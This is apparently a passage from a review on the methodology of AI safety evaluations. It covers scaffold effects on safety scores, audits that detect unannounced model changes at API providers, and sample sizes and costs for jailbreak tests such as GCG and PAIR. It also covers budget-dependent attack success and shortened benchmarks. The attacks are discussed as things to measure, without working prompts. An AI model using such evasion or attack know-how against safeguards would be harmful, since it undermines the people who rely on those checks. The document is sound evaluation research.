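Products often wrap a model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Gringras studied whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when it runs in a scaffold. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, a practice called pre-registration that is common in medicine and very rare in AI safety.

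The study gave 2,617 questions to each of six models in four configurations:

- In the direct configuration, the model received the question with a standard instruction and answered once.
- In the ReAct configuration, it could reason, use simple tools such as a calculator, and continue for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
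- In the map-reduce configuration, the model split the task into smaller questions, answered them separately, and combined the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and how a model handles requests that are dangerous or only sound dangerous. None of these involved attacks on the safeguards, so the results provide little direct evidence about attack success rates.

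After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent configuration each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin he had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model answered in a single step in about three quarters of cases. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of 14,441 records contain one.

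Much of the map-reduce effect may come from changing the question. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and when the model split a question, the answer options usually got lost. Gringras then ran a smaller experiment in which three copies of a model each saw the whole question and the scaffold combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct with this scaffold, and the same number were without it. On open-ended versions, the figures were 837 with it and 843 without.

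Changing the format had a larger effect. Open-ended versions of the same questions raised the score by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 points for bias, and lowered it by 9.2 points on MMLU, a capability benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras designed this experiment after the main results suggested it, so it is weaker evidence than the pre-registered part.

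The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 points. An evaluator who tested only one of these models in that scaffold and assumed the other would respond similarly would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes overall, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark, but the overall figure is a poor guide to how a particular scaffold will affect a particular model.

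The study has other limits. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build most of the software and then tested it as one of the six models, which might have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. The map-reduce result still holds when Opus is excluded. He added the sycophancy benchmark after discovering that his original questions didn't measure sycophancy, and he added one of the six models after the pre-registration. Each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the study can't separate the effect of an architecture from that of the wording of its prompts, and another team's map-reduce program might do better or worse.

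### Tracking token probabilities

Researchers have several ways to detect a change from outside. The most sensitive uses token probabilities, where the provider returns them. Chauvin and colleagues send a very short prompt, the letter "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest candidates. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is

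S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. To decide whether S is unusually large, they shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

They tried this on five small open-weight models, altering each in 58 ways and using ten queries per period. The detection score was the probability that an altered model would get a higher value of S than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Tracking token probabilities scored 0.915. A test that compared accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compared the text of longer answers scored 0.670. Probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but was less able to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

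Hourly sampling costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The difference matters to someone monitoring hundreds of services, but much less for a single study. At the same prices, comparing two periods once with the algebra questions costs about 75 cents, takes 1,000 queries per period and needs no token probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change during an eight-week study is about 12 per cent for one endpoint. For six endpoints, it is about 55 per cent if changes occur independently.

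But the rate differed considerably between providers. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host for customers. The 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot, showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. This suggests that OpenAI's snapshots stay fixed, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure changed once over roughly the same months.

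These are suspected changes because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier cases. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those, Nebius, added that it regularly makes changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Probability tracking also needs the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' survey of eleven services in March 2025, Anthropic was among the four that returned none. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and give it a stored reply. Even if the provider is honest, the method would miss some changes that matter to safety evaluations, because a new filter that blocks only harmful requests would leave the response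 to "x" unchanged.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

If the tested model has open weights, the researcher can compare the service with a copy of the model running on trusted hardware. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers per prompt locally. It scores every answer by how high its tokens tend to rank among the local model's predictions for the next token, then finds where the service's answer to each prompt ranks among the 100 local ones. If the two models are identical, these ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest, which a standard statistical test checks.

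The rank test reliably detected hidden instructions that encouraged harmful answers, the kind of change safety evaluators would most like to catch. It detected 4-bit quantisation moderately well, but could barely detect 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models. In repeated trials on real services, it flagged a Llama model at two providers at least 96 per cent of the time. It usually passed a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, which an older text-comparison test flagged every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials.

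These tests are weaker evidence of cheating than they first appear, because an honest provider may use different settings from the researcher's trusted copy of the model. Mei and colleagues tried to allow for this. Their method measures how improbable each answer is under the trusted copy, adjusts for a temperature setting that would make the whole batch more or less improbable, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the level of improbability expected from that copy. It reports a substitution only if this count exceeds the highest count the genuine model produces across 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

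One audit takes 200 requests, less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor. On 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues considered honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When they replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's, the audit detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. With the same allowance for honest variation, the rank test and the older text comparison detected no substitution at that rate. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, and the tests' inventors might have adapted them differently.

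Their own audit also failed seriously when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's platform with long answers. It detected the substitute at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. This kind of unannounced switch between neighbouring releases might well happen during a study.

Most methods work less well when a provider sends only some requests to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider sent a fifth of requests to an 8-bit version, the text-comparison test flagged the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal its size or precision, and classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time on quantised versions, no better than guessing. A provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions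 could send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts partly to make this harder, but they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

Cai and colleagues think secure enclaves could offer stronger proof of which model is running. In their trial on a small Llama model, an enclave reduced total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests. But the provider has to install the enclave and let customers verify it. Otherwise, outsiders can compare a closed model only with its own earlier behaviour, not with a trusted copy.

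### A procedure for a single study

The researcher should pin everything the API allows: a dated snapshot, one provider, the system message, the sampling settings and the maximum answer length. They should also turn off automatic routing in any gateway that chooses between providers. For every request, they should save the full input and output, the time, the settings, and whatever the service returns about the model that answered. Gringras could exclude the Gemini 2.5 Pro answers only because he could identify them.

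If a study runs one attack in the first week and another in the second, the effect of a filter added in between will look like a difference between the attacks. If the study alternates small batches of each attack, any change will affect both about equally.

Next, the researcher needs a fixed set of check queries to send before, during and after the main run. It should include the one-token prompt if the service returns log probabilities, and otherwise short factual questions, each repeated several times. It should also include some of the study's harmful requests, both unaltered and with one attack that sometimes works, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because these are most likely to reveal a new filter. All the check queries should come from the same account as the study, because a provider may treat an account more strictly after thousands of suspicious requests.

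The researcher can send the whole set several times at the start to measure how much the results vary between batches, then use that variation to set a threshold for a suspicious shift before seeing any later results. The threshold can't be very small. If the check uses 20 harmful requests with ten attempts each, and about half succeed, the difference between two batches has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so changes smaller than about ten points may go unnoticed.

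A shift in the check results could also come from the judge. To check, the researcher can have the judge re-score a fixed set of saved answers each time. If its verdicts change, the judge has changed, and the researcher can re-score the study's saved answers with a judge that stays fixed. If the verdicts stay the same, the tested system has probably changed.

When a check gives an abnormal result, nobody can say which version produced the answers collected since the last normal check. The researcher should discard or flag those answers, report the results from before and after that period separately, and rerun the missing part if the budget allows. This affects about a day of data if checks are daily, but it could affect the whole study if they are run only at the beginning and end.

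## Working out how large the test must be and what it costs

Even if the system stays the same, each new set of requests gives a somewhat different attack success rate. The smaller the difference a study has to detect, the more requests it needs, and the number of requests largely determines the cost.

### How precise a success rate is

The simplest statistical model assumes that an attack succeeds on each request with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of successes in n requests then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed success rate has a standard error of

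√(p(1 − p)/n).

Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The observed rate is 50 per cent, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. The lower end is the true success rate at which 75 or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 75 or fewer would be equally rare. So the attack's true success rate on such requests might be 43 per cent or 57 per cent.

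Precision improves only with the square root of the number of requests. Halving the width of that interval takes 600 requests, and an estimate within one point either way takes about 9,600.

Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be even larger, because models choose their words partly at random and people's requests differ from those in the test. Few papers report an uncertainty interval. According to Beyer and colleagues, key results in a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues would have been statistically inconclusive if the study had used only public collections of requests.

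### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more requests than measuring one, because both success rates are uncertain. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). If each model gets its own independent sample of requests, the number needed per model is about

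n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For rates of 50 and 45 per cent this gives 1,560. A standard correction, which allows for the fact that successes come in whole numbers, raises it to about 1,600. The same calculation for other pairs of rates gives:

| Success rates to tell apart | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 100 |
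| 50% and 40% | 400 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,600 |
| 5% and 2% | 650 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,500 |

A test with 100 requests can therefore reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. That is enough to detect the effect of an attack that raises the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, but not to rank models that are within a few points of each other. Well-defended models are also hard to compare, because telling them apart takes 2,500 requests even if one fails twice as often as the other.

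Researchers can reduce the number of requests needed by sending the same ones to both models and comparing the results request by request. The reduction depends on how often the results differ. If they differ on 20 per cent of requests, detecting a five-point gap takes about 630 requests instead of 1,600. If they differ on half, it still takes about 1,600. Researchers do not know this share in advance, so a small pilot study is useful for estimating it.

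Someone also has to write 1,600 good requests, at least three times as many as are in the usual public collections. Rewording existing requests to reach that number would add little information, because a model tends to treat near-copies alike. Beyer and colleagues note that popular collections such as AdvBench already consist mainly of short requests with a very repetitive structure. These collections probably contain less independent information than their size suggests.

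### When no attack succeeds

If an attack fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be around 1 per cent. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The researcher can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n attempts without a success give an upper limit of about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts.

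Whether a limit of 1 per cent is reassuring depends on the product. A service that received a million such requests could give 10,000 harmful answers. The limit also applies only to the attack the researcher tried, on requests like those in the test.

Showing that a model is weak takes a much smaller test. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate starts at 93 per cent. Beyer and colleagues accept small tests for this purpose, as long as the effect is large, and cite a study that used 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model reach very high success rates.

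### Why repeated answers do not replace new requests

It is easier to ask for ten answers to each of 150 requests than to write 1,500 requests. Both produce 1,500 answers, but they don't give the same precision, because some requests are much easier to get past the safeguards than others. With K answers to each of n requests, the variance of the overall success rate is

σ²/n + w/(nK),

where σ² measures how much the probability of success varies between requests, and w is the average variance between answers to the same request. More answers per request reduce only the part that contains w.

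Suppose the requests' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 150 requests and one answer each, the standard error is 4.1 points. Ten answers each reduce it to 2.6 points, and further answers cannot reduce it below 2.4. With one answer to each of 1,500 different requests, it would be 1.3 points. A researcher who treats ten answers to each of 150 requests as 1,500 independent trials will also report 1.3 points, half the true figure.

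(If the researcher cares only about those particular 150 requests, the variation between requests doesn't matter and repeated answers are as good as they look. But readers usually want to know about harmful requests in general.)

Two capability benchmarks from 2026 suggest that results can vary a little or a lot between repeated runs. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They ran two of the models three times on the same 72 tasks, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them, so more repeats would have added very little. In *CFAgentBench*, Srivastava (2026) tested agents on construction-company accounts. The best agent succeeded on a single attempt 67 per cent of the time, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 38 per cent of the 40 tasks, even with random sampling switched off.

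Repeats are necessary to measure how reliably a model refuses, or how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. A few repeats in a pilot study will show whether answers vary enough to justify paying for more.

### What one run costs

The cost of a test is roughly

N × K × R × M × (T × P + a + j),

where N is the number of requests, K the attempts per request, R the number of times the researcher repeats the whole test, and M the number of models. T is the number of tokens in an answer and P the price per token. The last two terms, a and j, are what the attacker model and the judge cost per attempt. An attack suite with several methods needs this sum for each of them.

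The formula leaves out the tokens that the tested model reads, which normally cost less than the tokens it writes. They add little to the cost of a short question but can make up most of the cost of a long conversation, because the model reads the whole history again at every turn. In one pass through MLE-bench, a capability benchmark of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

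K depends on the attack. Beyer and colleagues compare two well-known attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG searches with gradients. At its default settings, it needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's calculation) and 500 backward passes (which compute the gradients) for each request, but only one answer from the tested model and one verdict from the judge. PAIR uses a second model to search, and needs up to 60 each of attacker messages, answers from the tested model and verdicts.

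At 500 tokens each, PAIR's answers and messages take 60,000 forward passes, about a quarter as many as GCG. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because each GCG pass processes a whole prompt while each PAIR pass adds one token to a text. Counting arithmetic operations would be more exact, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge.

Because GCG needs gradients, researchers run it on an open-weight model and pay for hardware rather than tokens. Each request would take an estimated 17 minutes on a model with eight billion parameters, assuming 100 tokens per pass and a modern graphics processor running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for an H100 processor, 100 requests would cost about $70 and 1,600 about $1,100. Actual programs may well be several times slower.

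PAIR works through an API. With 1,600 requests, 60 answers per request and 500 tokens per answer, the tested model writes 48 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $20 per million output tokens, that costs $960 per model. Models that reason before they answer may write ten times as much, and providers usually charge for the reasoning too, so the same test could cost $9,600.

These figures depend heavily on the price per token. In April 2026, Hugging Face quoted $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models by then. The run with short answers would cost $3,600 at the higher price and about $19 at the lower one.

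The attacker model roughly doubles the cost if it generates as much text as the tested model at the same price. The judge model generates little text but must process every answer. Processing 480 million tokens costs $48 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's input price of $0.10 per million tokens, and $7,200 at Opus 4.1's price of $15. Testing six models three times each multiplies all these costs by 18. The tested models alone would then cost about $17,000 with short answers or $173,000 with long ones.

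In practice the cost is often lower, because an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, PAIR needs about 10 attempts per request on average. At 1 per cent it needs about 45, and if it never succeeds it uses all 60. So a robust model can cost six times as much to test as a weak one, and a budget based on a pilot with a weak model will be too small for a robust one.

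### Why agentic tests cost more

One run of an agentic test can use millions of tokens. Most published cost figures come from capability benchmarks, but agentic safety tests run the same kind of agent, so their costs should be broadly similar.

| Capability benchmark | Extent of the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
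| PaperBench | One agent, replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 |
| AutoformBench | Nine models on 341 proofs, 3,069 runs | $125,606 |

The first four figures come from Hugging Face. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a research project that tests agents under common conditions, and its runs cost an average of $1.84 each. Hugging Face estimates that a statistically credible version would need eight runs of each task, raising the total cost to about $320,000. Eight runs wouldn't make up for a small number of tasks, but they would show how reliable the agents are. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60 per cent in a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed in all eight.

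AutoformBench's runs cost $41 each, about 22 times as much as the leaderboard's. Arnal and colleagues tested newer models and allowed up to $200 per task. Failed runs accounted for 61.8 per cent of the spending. Costs also varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 tasks for about $4,000. Claude Fable 5 solved 181, but on the 129 tasks that all nine models solved, its typical cost was more than eight times that of the cheapest model, which was usually DeepSeek.

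The choice of scaffold can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 study of agent configurations in which the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

The best public figures for tests of dangerous capabilities are UK AISI's token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a purpose-built computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These tasks measure whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether its safeguards would stop the attack. Each of ten models attempted every task five times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

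If every attempt had reached that limit, each model would have used 17.75 billion tokens. At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens read or written, that is $17,750 per model and $177,500 for all ten. The actual cost was presumably lower, because an attempt ended once the model found the text. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, five times each with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At the same price, that would cost at most $500 per model, but it is only one task.

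Longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares how long a task takes skilled people with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software tasks. But if it holds more widely, the tests most relevant to serious misuse will also be among the most expensive.

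Even at these prices, agentic tests are not very precise. With 71 tasks, the 95 per cent interval around a success rate of 50 per cent is about 12 points either way, and repeating the tasks narrows it only somewhat. Distinguishing a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 45 per cent would take about 1,600 tasks per model, or $66,000 at AutoformBench's average cost per run.

Someone would also have to build those tasks. Srivastava planned a test set of 569 tasks, enough for an interval of about four points either way. He published specifications for 1,014 tasks, but had turned only 40 into validated, working tests when he ran his first comparison. With 40 tasks, the three models' intervals overlapped.

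### Why falling prices have not made testing cheap

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on capability benchmarks fell by a factor of about five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It combines the token prices of many models with the number of tokens each used on three benchmarks, which cover science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. The estimate for software engineering rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. The paper attributes a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition.

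Yet the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are often larger and write much longer reasoning. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed about the same or increased.

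Repeating a two-year-old safety test on a model of the same ability as the original might cost between a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of the original price. Evaluators who always test the newest models will see little of that saving, and may pay more each year. Most safety evaluations that inform a release decision are tests of the newest models.

Cheaper tokens also help attackers. AISI points out that more people can afford larger token budgets as the cost per token falls. If a determined person with $100 could buy 60 attempts at a request last year and can buy 600 this year, a test that stops at 60 attempts no longer covers what that person can do. The evaluator has to make ten times as many attempts to measure the same threat, so the test costs as much as it did before.

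### Success against spending

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the evaluator spent to get it. Take two hypothetical attacks. Attack A has a 20 per cent chance per attempt on half of the requests and no chance on the rest. Attack B has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on every request. If an attempt costs one cent, as it does in the PAIR example with short answers, the success rates are:

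| Attempts allowed | Spending limit per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | $0.10 | 45% | 18% |
| 30 | $0.30 | 50% | 45% |
| 60 | $0.60 | 50% | 70% |

A paper that allows ten attempts will find that A is much better, while one that allows 60 will find the opposite, and both will be correct for their own budget. Comparing A at 60 attempts with B at ten would be unfair, but published comparisons often treat GCG in a similar way. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG looks inefficient because researchers usually run it for its full default number of steps, although it reaches a significant success rate with far fewer.

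Beyer and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix either the budget or the success rate when they compare attacks. If the budget is fixed, evaluators compare success rates, as in a column of the table; if the success rate is fixed, they compare the number of attempts each attack needs. Reaching 40 per cent takes 8 attempts with A and 26 with B, while reaching 60 per cent takes 46 with B and is impossible with A. If one attack is better at every budget, the choice doesn't affect the ranking.

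In a July 2026 note, METR explains when a single score is enough, based on how the score changes with spending. If the score levels off at fairly low spending, the score at any reasonable budget above that point is sufficient for most purposes. If it is still rising at high spending, the score at a single budget is incomplete, and evaluators also need to report how much success increases with additional spending.

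Drawing this curve need not cost more than measuring its last point, because the evaluator only has to record how many tokens or attempts each success took. According to METR's note, however, results from partway through a long run match those of a shorter run only if the attacker would have done the same things on a smaller budget. An attacker who knows they have only ten attempts might start with the most promising one. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over many attempts, so the right-hand end of the curve can make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

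A count of the resources used in an attack should include everything the attack needs, such as the attacker model and any rented hardware. Evaluators measure these resources in units such as queries, processor time, money and arithmetic operations. Monetary cost is the easiest to interpret, but the figure goes out of date when prices change, so it makes sense to report token counts as well.

UK AISI's results show that testing with a single token budget can be misleading. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely helped on cyber tasks, because models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger productively. In the capture-the-flag suite, about 8 per cent of tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about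 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects comparisons over time. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. The estimate is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. An institute that kept its old limit for consistency would have underestimated both current capability and the rate of progress.

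Using more tokens doesn't always improve results. On HealthBench, a capability benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. Attackers can often do this, since they can see whether the model refused, so their success rate may well keep rising as they use more tokens.

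McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter for safety. Performance at low spending indicates what people with few resources could do, and at high spending, what a well-funded group could do. An evaluator who can afford only the low end can still report it honestly, as long as nobody takes the result as the most an attacker could achieve.

### What a small group can afford

Testing one model costs roughly these amounts at an illustrative price of $20 per million output tokens. The lower API figures are for 500-token answers and the higher ones for 5,000-token answers. They exclude the cost of the judge and, for PAIR, the attacker model.

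| Test | Cost per model |
|---|---|
| 1,306 harmless requests that sound dangerous, one answer each | $13 to $131 |
| 1,600 unaltered harmful requests, one answer each | $16 to $160 |
| GCG on 100 requests, small open-weight model | about $70 or more |
| GCG on 1,600 requests, small open-weight model | about $1,100 or more |
| PAIR on 1,600 requests, up to 60 attempts each | $960 to $9,600 |
| 1,600 agentic tasks, one run each at $41 | about $66,000 |

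The first row uses Beyer and colleagues' count of suitable requests in CoCoNot, a public collection. They point out that testing for excessive refusal needs only one answer per request, so even groups with little computing power can use large samples. The same is true of harmful requests without an attack, if the group can find enough.

With $10,000, a university group could run both of these tests on a dozen models and repeat them whenever a new version appears. It could also compare several gradient-based attacks on small open-weight models, or run PAIR at full size on a few closed models that give short answers. If the closed models reason at length, the same money would cover PAIR on only one of them, with almost nothing left to pay for the attacker model, the judge model or a repeat run.

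For agentic tests, $10,000 buys about 240 runs at AutoformBench's average cost. Running one model on 240 different tasks gives an interval of about six points either way. Splitting the runs between three models widens the interval to about 11 points either way for each model, which is enough to find a large difference but not to rank models of similar quality. Ranking five such models to within five points would cost about $330,000 at the same price per run. Smaller test sets and shared logs can reduce that cost, but for now only companies, government institutes and well-funded non-profits are likely to pay it.

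## Reducing the cost, and what is lost

The simplest way to reduce a test's computing time is to send fewer requests. At 17 minutes per request, running GCG on 50 requests takes one graphics processor about 14 hours, while 1,600 requests take 19 days. Beyer and colleagues would like much larger collections of requests, but they concede that small ones speed up research, let groups with little computing power take part, and can be enough to show a large effect.

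### Who pays for small test sets

Published studies have used different selections of 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. A researcher with a new attack can't compare its success rate with rates measured on other requests, so they have to rerun older attacks on their own selection, sometimes after reimplementing them. Beyer and colleagues argue that small test sets therefore make the field as a whole spend more.

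They don't estimate how much more, but a rough calculation is easy. A researcher who tests a new attack and b older ones on their own set of n requests needs n(b + 1) runs. If everybody used the same N requests and published the results, the researcher would need only N runs, for the new attack. With 50 requests and five older attacks, using separate sets takes 300 runs. For the same money, the researcher could run the new attack on a shared set of 300 requests, and the standard error would be less than half as large.

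This saving depends on the old results still being valid. That is realistic for an open-weight model with fixed settings, but a closed model may have changed since the earlier study. A paper about a new defence also gains less, because nobody has attacked that defence before, so the researcher has to run every attack.

As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark come with a small, fixed development set as well as the full set. Researchers would use the development set for quick experiments and the full set for their headline claims. They worry that reviewers will come to accept results from the small set as sufficient, leaving researchers no reason to run the full one. They want the documentation to state which claims each set can support, and reviewers to insist on the full set for key claims.

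Reviewers already accept papers that use 50 poorly documented requests, so they may also accept papers that use only the development set. Those papers would at least all use the same requests, but researchers might gradually tune their attacks and defences to those requests.

### Choosing requests by how much they reveal

Some requests distinguish between models much better than others, so evaluators can use past results to choose a small set of them instead of sampling at random. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) apply it to safety benchmarks.

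The evaluator starts with a table of past results, with a row for each model, a column for each request, and a 1 wherever the model answered safely. They then fit a statistical model in which the probability of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the language model's "ability", or its general tendency to answer safely. The request's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a safe answer is as likely as a harmful one. The request's discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of a safe answer rises with ability around that point.

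The next step is to choose requests that reveal the most about θ. The information in one answer is

a²P(1 − P),

which is largest when the outcome is uncertain. For a request with a = 2, it is 1 if the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering safely, but only 0.04 if the chance is 99 per cent. The evaluator can pick one fixed set that is informative for most models, or choose adaptively, updating the estimate of θ after each answer and then sending the most informative remaining request.

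Finally, the evaluator predicts the score on the full benchmark. One way is to calculate P for every request from the estimated θ and take the average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead fit a curve that relates past models' results on the short test to their full scores.

Researchers first showed that these methods work on capability benchmarks. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues then found that a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the computation gave nearly the same ranking. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, runs a small test on every model and a larger one only on the best. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to estimate scores on MMLU from 100 of its roughly 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2 per cent.

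The results for safety benchmarks are similar but less consistent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen requests predicted the full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random ones, and cost 97 to 99 per cent less than the full test. But most of the saving came from shortening the test rather than from choosing the requests adaptively. With 50 requests, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

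Spagliardi and colleagues measured only whether a short test ranked ten unseen models in the same order as the full test. On AIR-Bench 2024, 6 of the 5,694 requests gave a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. On HarmBench, random requests worked as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, 556 random questions gave a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection had not reached 0.90 with 3,000 questions.

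Neither study included attacks that search for a way past the safeguards. The tests they shortened need only one answer per request, which already makes them among the cheapest to run in full. Saving 99 per cent of that cost matters to a developer who tests hundreds of versions during training, or to anyone who pays people to read the answers, but it does little for a group that can't afford to run a suite of attacks.

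### Whether the predictions hold for new models

Both safety studies split their models at random, so the models they predicted resembled the ones used for fitting. An evaluator usually wants to test a model newer than any in the table. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined this situation using 11 prediction methods and 19 capability benchmarks.

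They first divided the models into known and new at random, then repeated the test with the weakest half as known and the strongest 30 per cent as new. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Questions per new model | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
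| GP-IRT, the tinyBenchmarks method | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with correction (AIPW) | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression did well on similar models and very badly on stronger ones. Using more questions hardly helped, and regression's error was still 11.1 points with 200 questions. GP-IRT lost its advantage over a simple average, though it was not seriously worse.

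AIPW was the only method that still beat the simple average overall. It uses the earlier models' results to predict how the new model would do on every question, including those it hasn't answered. It then adjusts the prediction according to the errors on the questions the model did answer. If the predictions are all too low by the same amount, this adjustment removes the error. But doubling the random sample helped more than any of the methods.

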